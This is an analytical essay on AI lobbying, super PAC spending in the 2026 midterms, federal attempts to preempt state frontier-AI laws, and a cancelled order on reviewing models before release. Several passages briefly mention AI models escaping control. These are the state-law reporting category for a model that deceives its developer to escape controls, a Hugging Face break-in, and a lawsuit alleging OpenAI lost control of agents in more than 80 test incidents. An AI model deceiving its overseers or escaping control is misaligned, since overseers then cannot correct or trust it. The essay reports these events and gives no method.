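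Issue One counted 324 lobbyists working for Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI in the second quarter, including 111 paid for by Alphabet. Thirty-one of the 324 worked for outside firms that represented at least two of the six companies. Across all clients, Washington lobbyists earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government. Trade groups report much smaller sums, with TechNet at $440,000 for the second quarter and NetChoice at $60,000. But they lobby for many members at once, and their filings don't show what each member wanted.

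Anthropic's filings show that its lobbyists met lawmakers in both chambers and officials at the White House, Commerce and Treasury, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). The subjects they listed included export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards. These are consistent with Anthropic's public proposals, but a company that opposed safety standards could list the same subject.

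### Super PACs and the nonprofits beside them

A super PAC mostly buys advertising. It may not give money to candidates or coordinate with them, and it reports its donors and spending to the Federal Election Commission. A nonprofit advocacy group can also campaign, as long as elections are not its main purpose, and can generally keep its donors secret. If the nonprofit gives to a super PAC, the super PAC's public reports list the nonprofit but not the nonprofit's donors.

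The super PAC Leading the Future launched in August 2025 and borrowed its model from the cryptocurrency industry. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, describes how the crypto super PAC Fairshake raised a huge fund in 2024, attacked candidates who wanted strict rules and rewarded friends in both parties. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, each gave it $25 million, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna are also among the largest donors. They gave as individuals, so their gifts don't establish OpenAI's position.

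Public First started a few months later to oppose it and supports stronger safeguards. Amodei gave $1 million. *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress* (Earle, 2026) reports that Anthropic has given $40 million in two gifts to Public First Action, the network's nonprofit. Sledge reports that Anthropic barred the use of its money on elections. This has limited effect because a gift for policy campaigns frees other donors' money for election advertising.

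Public First Action said it had raised $80 million by the end of June 2026. Leading the Future said it had raised $125 million by the end of 2025, and it had just over $20 million left after the election. Its spending on particular races explains only part of the difference. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarizes The Intercept's finding that the network routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. A watchdog alleges that this broke disclosure rules. Leading the Future did not respond to The Intercept's request for comment.

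Meta set up its own committees and, according to Issue One, pledged tens of millions of dollars to two super PACs. Much of its effort has gone into state politics. Johnson and Kimelman (2026), in *Google and Meta spent big this election cycle*, report that technology interests, including Google and Meta, spent tens of millions on California races that could shape the state's rules on AI and data centers. Campaigns for state office report to state agencies, so the national totals for House and Senate races exclude this money.

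### The midterm record

AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections, according to a tracker by the writer Molly White that Stan cites. Sledge found that the two main networks spent $50.7 million of it in the primaries, including $21.3 million on one candidate. By late October, only 5% of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election. Leading the Future eventually spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly on safe seats.

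These are some of the races in which one or both camps spent money:

| Race | AI money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York 12th District, Democratic primary | Leading the Future: over $8.1 million against Alex Bores. Public First: about $15 million for him | Bores lost |
| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future: $4.1 million to $4.8 million for Darline Graham (R), depending on the count | Graham lost |
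| North Carolina 1st District | Leading the Future: $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R) in her primary. Guardrails Alliance, which wants stronger rules: $612,000 against her in November | Buckhout won the primary and lost in November |
| Colorado 8th District | Public First: $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R) | Evans lost |
| Alabama 2nd District | Public First: $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R) in his primary | Marques won the primary and lost in November |
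| Nebraska, Senate | Public First: $263,000 for Pete Ricketts (R) in his primary | Ricketts won |

Most of the table comes from *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026). In the most expensive AI race of the year, the side that wanted more regulation spent nearly twice as much as the other side and lost. That spending contradicts a common complaint about AI money. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation."

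Leading the Future had mixed results in the primaries. In Texas, its Republican arm, American Mission, helped three candidates win nominations. It paid for nearly half of the advertising for one of them, Chris Gober, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). In Illinois, AI and crypto groups spent nearly $20 million and often lost (Fortune, 2026).

A super PAC's win rate is a poor measure of its influence, because the group can raise it by spending on races that its favored candidates are going to win anyway. In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, White (2026) examined the record of Fairshake, which advertised a success rate of about 92%. Its candidates won all 74 races in which they were favorites but only 10 of 18 competitive ones, and about half of its $154.5 million went to losing efforts. Leading the Future's general election spending in safe seats would inflate its win rate in the same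 way.

The losses also don't prove that the money was useless, because a candidate who lost by five points might have lost by eight without the advertising. Democrats won both chambers, and most of the Republicans whom either AI camp supported in close races lost. Many voters were also angry about data centers, which *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) describes as a factor in key races. Graham's opponent called her "Data Center Darline." Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

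Executives and company committees also give smaller sums directly to candidates, within legal limits. According to Citation Needed, White's publication, people and committees tied to AI companies gave $231,300 to Senator Dan Sullivan of Alaska and $146,751 to Representative Zach Nunn of Iowa, who lost.

### Comments, advice and jobs

Official consultations are the most open channel. When an agency makes a rule, it must answer public comments, which leaves a written record, and the White House office that reviews draft rules logs its meetings with outsiders. But these duties don't apply to plans, executive orders and voluntary agreements, which make up most federal AI policy since 2025. The consultation on the AI Action Plan in early 2025 drew more than 10,000 comments. The government published them, including OpenAI's and Google's requests, but officials didn't have to explain whose advice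 they took.

Advice to congressional staff is harder to see. In 1995 Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment, which explained technical subjects to members. Staff members who cover AI alongside several other subjects depend on outsiders, and the people who know most about frontier models often work for the companies that build them. The lobbying law exempts committee testimony and written answers to an official's specific questions, so a company could supply the explanation a bill is based on without reporting a lobbying contact. The Freedom of Information Act does not cover Congress, so the public cannot use it to request that explanation from congressional offices.

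Outside funders also pay for experts who work inside government offices. In 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, a foundation with personal and financial ties to Anthropic, funded the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which places AI fellows with lawmakers and agencies. The fellows may give good advice, but the worry is that the funder influences which experts staff members consult.

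People also move between government and industry. Tony Samp, the founding director of the Senate AI Caucus, leads AI policy work at the law firm DLA Piper, which has lobbied for OpenAI. Richard Burr, a former chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, works there too, according to Bloomberg Government. Scott Kupor was a managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz before he took over the government's personnel office and joined the Super Intelligence Force. David Sacks, a venture capitalist, became Trump's AI adviser and later played a part in the cancelled signing of an order on reviewing models before release.

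Federal law requires senior officials to disclose their investments and bars former senators from lobbying Congress for two years after they leave office. During that time, former senators can still advise colleagues who lobby.

Some industry leaders formally advise the White House while remaining at their companies. Issue One notes that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Marc Andreessen sit on the White House's AI advisory council. Issue One also says the White House intervened to spare Zuckerberg and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, from testifying at a Senate hearing on child safety planned for July 2026.

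Companies can also pay for things the president wants. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*, an article in an AI newsletter, reports that Alphabet, Apple, Meta and Microsoft pledged money for the new White House ballroom, and that the Brockmans gave $25 million to the president's political action committee. None of these payments would appear in a company's lobbying total.

### Regulatory capture

The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often obtain regulation for their own benefit, for example to keep out competitors. Later writers extended the idea to industries that weaken or prevent rules. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss set a demanding test for regulatory capture in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014). A researcher has to identify the policy that would serve the public, show that actual policy moved away from it toward the industry's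 interests, and show that the industry intended this and acted to bring it about. Large lobbying budgets are evidence that the industry acted, but they don't establish the other parts of the test.

In debates about AI, people use "regulatory capture" to describe opposite fears. Those who want strong rules worry that companies will prevent them, while many conservatives worry that the largest companies will write rules that only they can afford to follow. In a newspaper column, *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, Carney (2026) argues that "capture" is the wrong word for the second case because the big companies originated the rules themselves. Stigler would still have called it capture, since his theory was largely about rules that an industry had sought.

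Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), the main early study of the subject. They asked which outcomes would amount to regulatory capture in the United States and how companies might bring them about. The experts worried most about an absence of regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that put too much weight on some goals over others. Fifteen named agenda-setting as a means of capture, in which a company influences what officials treat as the problem. Thirteen named advocacy, which includes lobbying, ten named the industry's influence on academic research, and nine named its control over information. The social status of industry figures and the media were each mentioned by seven.

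Seventeen interviews can't measure how often these channels of influence work, and the experts spoke before Leading the Future existed. Their answers are still a reason to treat the newer evidence with caution. Issue One, POGO and The Intercept count dollars and lobbyists because the law requires companies to report them. Filings don't record agenda-setting, the channel the experts named most often. A company that had persuaded officials to think of AI mainly as a race with China might need fewer lobbyists.

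### How to infer influence

One way to trace lobbying influence is to compare a law or plan with what companies asked for beforehand. If unusual wording from a company's proposal appears in a bill, the drafters very probably drew on that proposal, directly or through someone else. A shared idea is much weaker evidence. The AI Action Plan contained versions of Anthropic's 2025 requests on model testing and chip exports, but the administration did not favor Anthropic, and officials had their own reasons for wanting these measures. Comparing texts also misses successful requests to keep something out of a bill.

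The timing of lobbying spending can mislead about its effect, because companies may spend more in response to government action. Anthropic spent a record amount on lobbying in the quarter when the Commerce Department put export controls on its models. OpenAI's lobbying spending also reached its highest level up to then in a quarter when the government delayed its latest model. Government threats probably drove some of the spending in both cases. The controls on Anthropic's models were lifted in early July. Lobbying may have helped, but so may the technical negotiations going on at the same time.

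Officials sometimes explain what changed their minds, and a specific account of who called whom, and when, is better evidence than a pattern in spending. The account is stronger if documents or several people with different interests confirm it. But an official who gave in to a donor will rarely admit it, and a lobbyist who wants new clients may exaggerate.

*Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (2016), by Joshua Kalla and David Broockman, reports an experiment in which a political group asked 191 congressional offices for meetings. Senior officials made themselves available three to four times as often when the request revealed that the attendees were donors. Because the offices that learned this were chosen at random, the experiment is good evidence that donations buy access, but it doesn't show that the meetings changed any votes.

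*Revolving Door Lobbyists* (2012), by Jordi Blanes i Vidal, Mirko Draca and Christian Fons-Rosen, found that the revenue of lobbyists who had worked for a senator fell by 24% when that senator left office. Clients had evidently been paying for the connection to the senator as well as the lobbyist's expertise.

Researchers can't yet do much to test whether campaign donations affect how members of Congress vote on frontier AI. Congress has held few recorded votes on the subject, and the winners of the 2026 races don't take their seats until January 2027. Even with more votes, a correlation between donations and voting would be hard to interpret, since donors prefer candidates who already agree with them.

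### One race, from the money to the result

The public record of the New York primary covers the donors, the spending and the result. Alex Bores, a state assemblyman, had co-written the RAISE Act, New York's law on frontier developers. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing his run for Congress, and some of its ads attacked his past work for the data company Palantir rather than his AI bill. Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Fortune (2026) puts the total for both sides at $27 million, which is higher than other counts. Bores finished second in June to Micah Lasher, another assemblyman.

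The first gap in the causal chain is between the advertising and the votes, because nobody can know how Bores's primary would have gone without the AI money. More of that money supported him than opposed him, so the balance of spending cannot explain his defeat. Negative advertising may have worked better than positive advertising. Or voters may have disliked seeing two AI companies fight over their district, in which case his supporters' money could have hurt him too.

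Leading the Future defeated one author of an AI law without obviously gaining an opponent of such laws. Lasher also campaigned on AI safety, and on election night he said he would not be "taking my cues from either of you," meaning the two AI companies. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) judged that candidates who wanted AI safety rules were far from silenced by the June primaries, and that the spending had made AI more visible to voters. Bores said much the same about his own race.

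The spending may still have influenced lawmakers who were not on the ballot. Fairshake's power in Congress came largely from lawmakers' fear of becoming its next target, and Leading the Future copied its methods. But a legislator who drops a bill to avoid an $8 million campaign against them has no reason to say so, and no filing would record the decision.

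## The push to override state AI laws

A super PAC can punish a legislator who writes a state law, but only Congress or the courts can override the law. Between May 2025 and March 2026, the White House and its allies in Congress tried four times to get state AI laws overridden. They targeted the states because only state statutes impose safety duties on frontier developers in the United States. Brookings observes that, without federal action, California has become the "test bed" for governing frontier models.

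### What California and New York require

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. The text, which the legal database AGORA reproduces in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, the same threshold as Biden's reporting rule. Most of its duties apply to "large frontier developers," which are those that, together with their affiliates, earned more than $500 million in the previous year.

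A large developer must publish a frontier AI framework and follow it. If it skips a test it promised in the framework, it can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. The company writes the framework itself, so it can reduce its risk of penalties by promising little. When it releases a new model, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and explain how far outside evaluators took part, but California cannot block the release because of bad results. The company may not make materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Every three months, or on another schedule it chooses, it must send the state a summary of the risks from models it uses internally.

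New York's RAISE Act, in its final form, copies most of this. The main differences are in the deadlines and the enforcement, as the text of New York State Senate's *S. 8828* shows:

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
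| Deadline if lives are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Registration | None | Large developers file a disclosure statement every two years and pay the office's costs |

Smaller frontier developers must report incidents and publish basic facts about each model, but the penalty clauses name only the large ones.

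Under both laws, an incident is in most cases reportable only if someone died or was injured, or a catastrophic risk came true. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to escape controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk. The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody, so whether a similar event would be reportable could depend on how a state interprets this exception. Both states exempt incident reports from public records law and will publish only anonymized summaries.

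Illinois enacted a third law, SB 315, in mid-2026. It requires large developers to hire independent auditors, a provision that supporters of the other two laws had wanted but failed to get. According to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, the requirement starts in 2028.

### How companies lobbied on the two laws

SB 53 was California's second attempt to regulate frontier AI. Newsom had vetoed a tougher bill, SB 1047, in 2024 after OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz opposed it. CCIA's *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025) recounts his objection that the bill was too broad and did not focus on actual risk. According to the Carnegie Endowment, state bills then moved away from liability and toward transparency, partly in response to the fight over SB 1047. The law firm Steptoe notes that earlier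 California proposals included third-party audits and a "kill switch," both of which were dropped.

Legislators narrowed SB 53 further before passing it. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, they cut the maximum penalty from $10 million, protected statements made in good faith, and limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm. Anthropic endorsed the bill, while the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet opposed it. OpenAI did not ask Newsom to veto it, but in August 2025 it urged him to treat a developer as complying with state rules if the developer had signed a safety agreement with a federal agency or joined the European Union's code of practice.

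The final law contains a narrow version of that idea. California may accept compliance with a federal standard in place of its own, but only for incident reports, and only if the federal standard is at least roughly as strict. The clause may not have come from OpenAI's request, since state laws often try to avoid duplicate paperwork, and it gives the company much less than it asked for.

New York's bill changed more. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 banned developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final text has no such ban. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on 19 December 2025, after legislators agreed to amend it to match California's law more closely, according to Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendments also cut the maximum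 penalties by 90%, leaving $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for any later one.

Andreessen Horowitz had argued that laws like the RAISE Act were unconstitutional and unlikely to make anyone safer, and Leading the Future was already campaigning against Bores, the law's co-author. Hochul gave a different reason for the changes, writing in a memorandum that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). She could have held that view without any lobbying, and California's law was a ready-made alternative. The industry wanted a weaker law and got one, but the public record doesn't establish how much of the change its lobbying caused.

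### The ten-year moratorium

The first federal attempt came before either governor had signed anything. In May 2025, Republicans on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, led by Brett Guthrie of Kentucky, added a moratorium to the budget bill that contained most of Trump's domestic program. It would have barred states for ten years from enforcing laws that regulated AI models, AI systems or automated decisions, with exceptions for laws that treated AI like any other technology. It set no federal safety rules in their place. The House passed the bill by one vote, and at least one Republican who voted for it, Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia, said afterward that she had not known it included the moratorium.

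Cruz championed the idea in the Senate, and the administration supported it. The Financial Times reported in June that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft were urging senators to keep it. Anthropic's Amodei publicly opposed it as too blunt.

Because the budget bill needed only a simple majority, Senate rules required every provision to affect federal spending or revenue. Cruz therefore turned the ban into a condition on federal funding. In the final drafts, states that accepted a share of $500 million in new broadband funding would have had to pause their AI laws or risk losing their existing broadband money. *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order* (Bullock, 2025) explains that a state could have kept its laws by turning down the new money.

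Opposition came from both parties. Forty state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors wrote to Congress opposing the moratorium. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, worried about children's safety and about her state's law protecting musicians from AI imitations of their voices. On 29 June she and Cruz agreed to shorten the moratorium to five years and exempt such laws, provided they did not burden AI too heavily. She abandoned the deal a day later because she had concluded that this condition could undo the protection. She then joined Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, in proposing to remove the moratorium entirely. Early on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voting to keep it.

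The margin exaggerates the opposition to preemption, because many of the 99 senators who voted to strike the provision still wanted preemption in some form. Cruz himself voted to strike it once the compromise had collapsed, since holding out would have gained him nothing and might have delayed a bill that Trump wanted within days. The vote shows that almost no senator would defend this version at that moment.

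### The defense bill

Supporters tried again in November 2025. Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, said Republicans were considering adding preemption to the annual defense bill. On 18 November Trump called for a single federal standard in place of 50 state ones and urged Congress to include it in the defense bill or pass it separately. Leading the Future's nonprofit arm announced a $10 million campaign for a national standard around the same time.

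Party leaders never published a settled text of the measure, so nobody outside the talks could say which state laws it would have overridden or whether it would have set any federal duties. Opponents objected partly to this secrecy. Thirty-six state attorneys general opposed the measure, as did Republicans including Hawley and Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis. The defense bill also needed Democratic votes in the Senate. In early December Scalise conceded that the defense bill was the wrong place for the measure, and Congress passed the bill without it.

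### The order of 11 December 2025

Congress was unwilling to act, so Trump signed an order himself. A photograph accompanying *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (Levy, 2026) shows him displaying the signed order with Cruz, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and David Sacks, the president's AI adviser, beside him.

A draft had leaked three weeks earlier. According to Bullock, it criticized SB 53 by name, dismissed catastrophic risk as speculation, and blamed such laws on "sophisticated proponents of a fear-based regulatory capture strategy." In October Sacks had accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering." The similar wording is good evidence that Sacks or someone echoing him worked on the draft. The passage is missing from the final version, which singles out only a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination. It is not publicly known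 who removed the passage or why.

In *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), Trump directed federal officials to challenge state AI laws through the courts, federal funding and regulatory agencies, and to draft a bill for Congress. The text does not itself cancel any state law.

The attorney general had 30 days to create an AI Litigation Task Force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Justice Department set one up in January 2026. One suggested argument is that state laws interfere with interstate commerce. The Constitution gives Congress power over that commerce, and courts have inferred that states may not burden it unfairly even where Congress has not legislated. Andreessen Horowitz had made this argument against state AI laws in September 2025.

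Bullock, who works at the Institute for Law & AI, thinks a challenge to the frontier laws under the dormant Commerce Clause would probably fail. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court held that states mainly violate this rule when they deliberately favor local businesses over outsiders. SB 53 doesn't do that, and several of the developers it regulates are based in California. A 1970 test also lets a judge strike down a law whose burden on commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. But the judge would have to decide that a legislature had misjudged the safety benefits, and the Court has been reluctant to have judges make such decisions.

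The Justice Department chose a different argument for its first case. On 9 April 2026 xAI sued to stop Colorado's law, which required companies to take reasonable care against discrimination by AI systems used for decisions such as hiring and lending. The federal government joined the suit on 24 April, the first time it had done so against a state AI law, according to PPC Land (2026). It argued that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, pointing to an exception for algorithms meant to increase diversity or redress past discrimination. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* notes that the department's announcement did not mention the task force and that its complaint did not discuss effects on other states.

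Colorado replaced the law before any judge ruled. On 14 May Governor Jared Polis signed a version based on notifying people, which the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, says removes many safety and testing requirements. The lawsuit probably added pressure, but Polis had disliked the original law since he signed it and had supported federal preemption to get rid of it, and legislators had already postponed it once. The administration got much of what it wanted in Colorado, but no precedent it could use elsewhere. An equal protection argument would be of little use against SB 53, which does not deal with discrimination.

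**The list of "onerous" laws.** The Commerce Department had until 11 March 2026 to publish a review of state laws and name the ones it considered too burdensome. The review was still overdue in late April, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). The delay also held up the broadband penalty, which applies to states whose laws are on the list, and the Federal Communications Commission's 90-day deadline for considering a national disclosure standard, which starts only when Commerce publishes the list.

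**Federal money.** States with listed laws were to lose access to part of a $42.45 billion broadband program that Congress created in 2021. About $21 billion of the program is for purposes other than building networks. Trump also told every agency to consider requiring states that receive its discretionary grants to have no conflicting AI law, or to sign a binding agreement not to enforce one while they receive the money. Discretionary grants to state and local governments exceed $250 billion a year.

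Bullock considers this the part most likely to change what states do. Its legality is uncertain. Congress set the formula for distributing the broadband money and did not authorize withholding it over AI policy. In November 2025, a federal court in Rhode Island struck down similar conditions that tied transportation grants to immigration enforcement. But the broadband statute makes the government's decisions unusually hard to challenge, because in cases brought under it a court can overturn them only for corruption, fraud or misconduct.

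A state might give in before finding out who is right. The threat is most serious for small, rural states with tight budgets, many of them Republican. California and New York can better afford to lose the money, and they wrote the laws that matter most to frontier developers.

**Agency preemption.** Congress has given the Federal Communications Commission authority over telecommunications, and AI is not a telecommunications service. Even Lawrence Spiwak, a supporter of preemption whom Bullock quotes, called the attempt to override state AI laws through the commission a "Quixotic exercise in futility."

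Trump also told the Federal Trade Commission to explain when its ban on deceptive practices overrides state laws that make AI models alter truthful answers. The commission missed its March deadline and voted 2 to 0 on 1 July to seek comments on a draft policy statement. Under the draft, a law like Colorado's is preempted where it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). Colorado had replaced its law by then. A policy statement explains how an agency interprets a statute but cannot preempt state law by itself, although companies could cite it in court. Bullock found no earlier case of the commission using its ban on deceptive practices to override state civil rights or consumer protection laws.

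Finally, Trump told his advisers to write a bill that would preempt conflicting state laws. The bill was to exempt state laws on child safety, data center infrastructure, and states' own purchasing and use of AI. These exemptions apply only to the bill, so the Justice Department could still sue over a child safety law, and an agency could still try to withhold money because of one.

By late November 2026, neither the task force nor the trade commission's theory had produced a court ruling. New York and Illinois enacted frontier AI laws after the order. Six months after the order, Levy found that states were regulating AI more than before, though with narrower bills. He says the bills were narrower largely because governors had vetoed or derailed broader ones. The order may also have made some legislators more cautious.

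### The March 2026 framework

On 20 March 2026, the White House recommended that Congress adopt a "minimally burdensome national standard" for AI. States could not regulate how companies develop AI models, or penalize a developer when someone else uses its model to break the law. They would keep their general laws, including those that protect children and consumers, and could still decide where data centers go. The White House also asked Congress not to create a new AI regulator.

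The framework proposed limiting state regulation of frontier developers while adding very few federal requirements. SB 53 and the RAISE Act both regulate AI development, and the framework included no equivalent duties to replace the ones in those laws. EPIC called it "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems."

Congress did not enact federal preemption of state AI laws. The June House draft proposed preempting them for three years, as described in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), but by November its Democratic co-author, Trahan, wanted a federal minimum standard that states could exceed instead.

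### What uniform rules would gain and lose

States passed 145 AI laws in 2025, over 50% more than the year before, according to S&P Global. They cover subjects from hiring software to chatbots for children, and a company that sells nationally has to check all of them. The growth has continued, according to the Computer & Communications Industry Association's *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year* (Jones, 2026). Colorado is the best example for supporters of preemption. The state passed an ambitious law, its governor regretted it, and companies across the country spent two years preparing for requirements that never took effect. Bullock, who doubts most of the order's legal theories, also thinks the Colorado law was bad.

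The case is much weaker for the frontier laws. California, New York and Illinois use nearly identical definitions, and a developer can satisfy all three by meeting the strictest version of each duty. A company that reports an incident within 72 hours has also met California's 15-day deadline. According to the GW Regulatory Studies Center, developers will probably follow the strictest version everywhere, which would make the three laws a national standard in practice. OpenAI has endorsed that outcome, calling it "reverse federalism." Start-ups, a particular concern of the December order, are exempt from most of these duties if they have less than $500 million in revenue.

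The three laws could still diverge. New York's new office can write its own rules, and Illinois already requires audits that the others do not. States also have no access to the classified information that might be necessary to test seriously for weapons risks. These are good reasons to pass a federal law, but they don't justify canceling the state duties before one exists.

If the original moratorium had passed, California could not have enforced SB 53 until 2035. Developers could have kept publishing frameworks, as most already did voluntarily, but they would have had no legal obligation to follow them or to report dangerous incidents to a government office. Even some advocates of light regulation want to keep duties of this kind. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, calls mandatory transparency "the right starting point" for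 a technology that changes too fast for detailed rules.

### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, alleging that the company ignored warning signs, monitored its experiments poorly and misled the public about its safety practices. According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27 (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out over a problem that every major AI company has found, and that it had since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). No court has ruled on the allegations.

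Bonta based the case on California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on public nuisance, an old doctrine covering conduct that endangers a community. Both apply to every kind of business. The 2025 moratorium and the March framework both exempted general laws like these, so a suit like this might survive preemption even if SB 53 did not.

Lawsuits by a state attorney general would be a poor substitute for SB 53. They usually come after something has gone wrong and can take years, while SB 53 requires disclosures before or at a model's release. SB 53 can also support those lawsuits, because the safety practices a company must publish give the state specific promises to compare with its conduct.

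Bonta is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two OpenAI entities. The total could be trivial or very large, depending on how the court counts violations. He also wants the court to order the company to stop the alleged practices and give up any profits from them.

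## How a plan to review models before release became voluntary

On 7 April 2026, less than three weeks after the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome" national standard, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. The company kept the model from the public because it was unusually good at finding security flaws in software, and hackers could have used it to attack banks, hospitals and governments. Only a small group of partners, including large technology firms and banks, could use it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, soon called Wall Street chief executives to an urgent meeting about the risks (O'Brien, 2026, *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting*).

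CAISI was already testing some models before release under voluntary agreements. Mythos raised the question of whether the government should review every model this capable, and whether a company should have to wait for the result before releasing its model.

### From "an FDA drug" to a voluntary draft

On 6 May Kevin Hassett, who directs the White House's National Economic Council, told Fox Business that officials were studying an order for models that might create security risks. He said developers would release them "after they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug," according to Claims Journal's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026). The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must approve the evidence that a new drug is safe and works before the drug can be sold, so the same rule for AI would be a licensing system.

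The White House soon backed away. Susie Wiles, the chief of staff, posted that the administration was "not in the business of picking winners and losers." The Daily Signal's *Administration Mulls AI Regulation Executive Orders, but Substance in Flux* (2026) took this as a sign that FDA-style approval was unlikely. Inside the administration, Wiles also played down Hassett's remarks, according to Tech Policy Press.

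David Sacks answered Hassett publicly. He had left his post as Trump's AI and crypto adviser in March but still co-chaired the president's council of science and technology advisers. He told Fox Business that Chinese and other models would have advanced hacking abilities within six months, so the country should strengthen its computer systems. On his podcast he called concern about Mythos legitimate, but said that government approval before release was "solving a problem that didn't really exist," because Anthropic and others were already holding such models back. *Who killed Trump's AI order?* (Pigman, 2026) also quotes him accusing "AI ideologues or doomers" of using Mythos to build permanent new government machinery.

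Sacks's two arguments are hard to reconcile. If many developers were about to have models like Mythos, restraint by the first few would not protect anyone for long. He was right, though, that an American review would do nothing about Chinese models.

Others in Trump's coalition wanted stricter rules. Days before the planned signing, Steve Bannon, a longtime Trump ally, and more than 60 other conservatives urged the president to make testing mandatory. But by then the draft order only invited companies to take part. The largest retreat, from the approval Hassett had talked about to a voluntary review, therefore came before the signing was cancelled. No mandatory draft has become public, so Hassett may have been describing an early idea or exaggerating.

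### The cancelled signing of 21 May

On Wednesday 20 May the White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to a signing the next afternoon. It canceled the ceremony about three hours before the start, when some executives were already on planes, according to *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026).

Trump told reporters that he postponed signing the order because he disliked "certain aspects" of it and that it "could have been a blocker," according to Insurance Journal's *Trump Postpones Signing AI Security Order Over Parts He Disliked* (2026). He also said he did not want to get in the way of the American lead over China. These remarks are strong evidence of how he wanted to explain the decision, but he did not say which aspects he disliked.

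The evidence that Sacks took his objections directly to Trump is good, although it comes from unnamed officials. The most detailed account is the Washington Post's *Silicon override* (2026). Science adviser Michael Kratsios, staff secretary Will Scharf and national cyber director Sean Cairncross, who were all involved in the drafting, had briefed Sacks earlier that week. Sacks told them he could accept the order but wanted to shorten the period for which companies would have to share their models. He then went to the president without telling them. News reports differ on whether he did so on Wednesday night or Thursday morning.

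According to the Post's sources, Sacks warned that a voluntary system could become mandatory in practice, with companies waiting for approval before each release. He thought the United States could lose its lead over China as a result, while some officials feared that China would use new American models for attacks if nobody reviewed them first. He also said the review would delay small updates. The drafters replied that companies would share models at most 90 days in advance, so minor updates would not have to wait.

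Finally, Sacks argued that a future administration could abuse the system. The drafters answered that the order would not bind future presidents. That was legally correct, but a successor who wanted compulsory reviews would already have a working test and people who knew how to run it.

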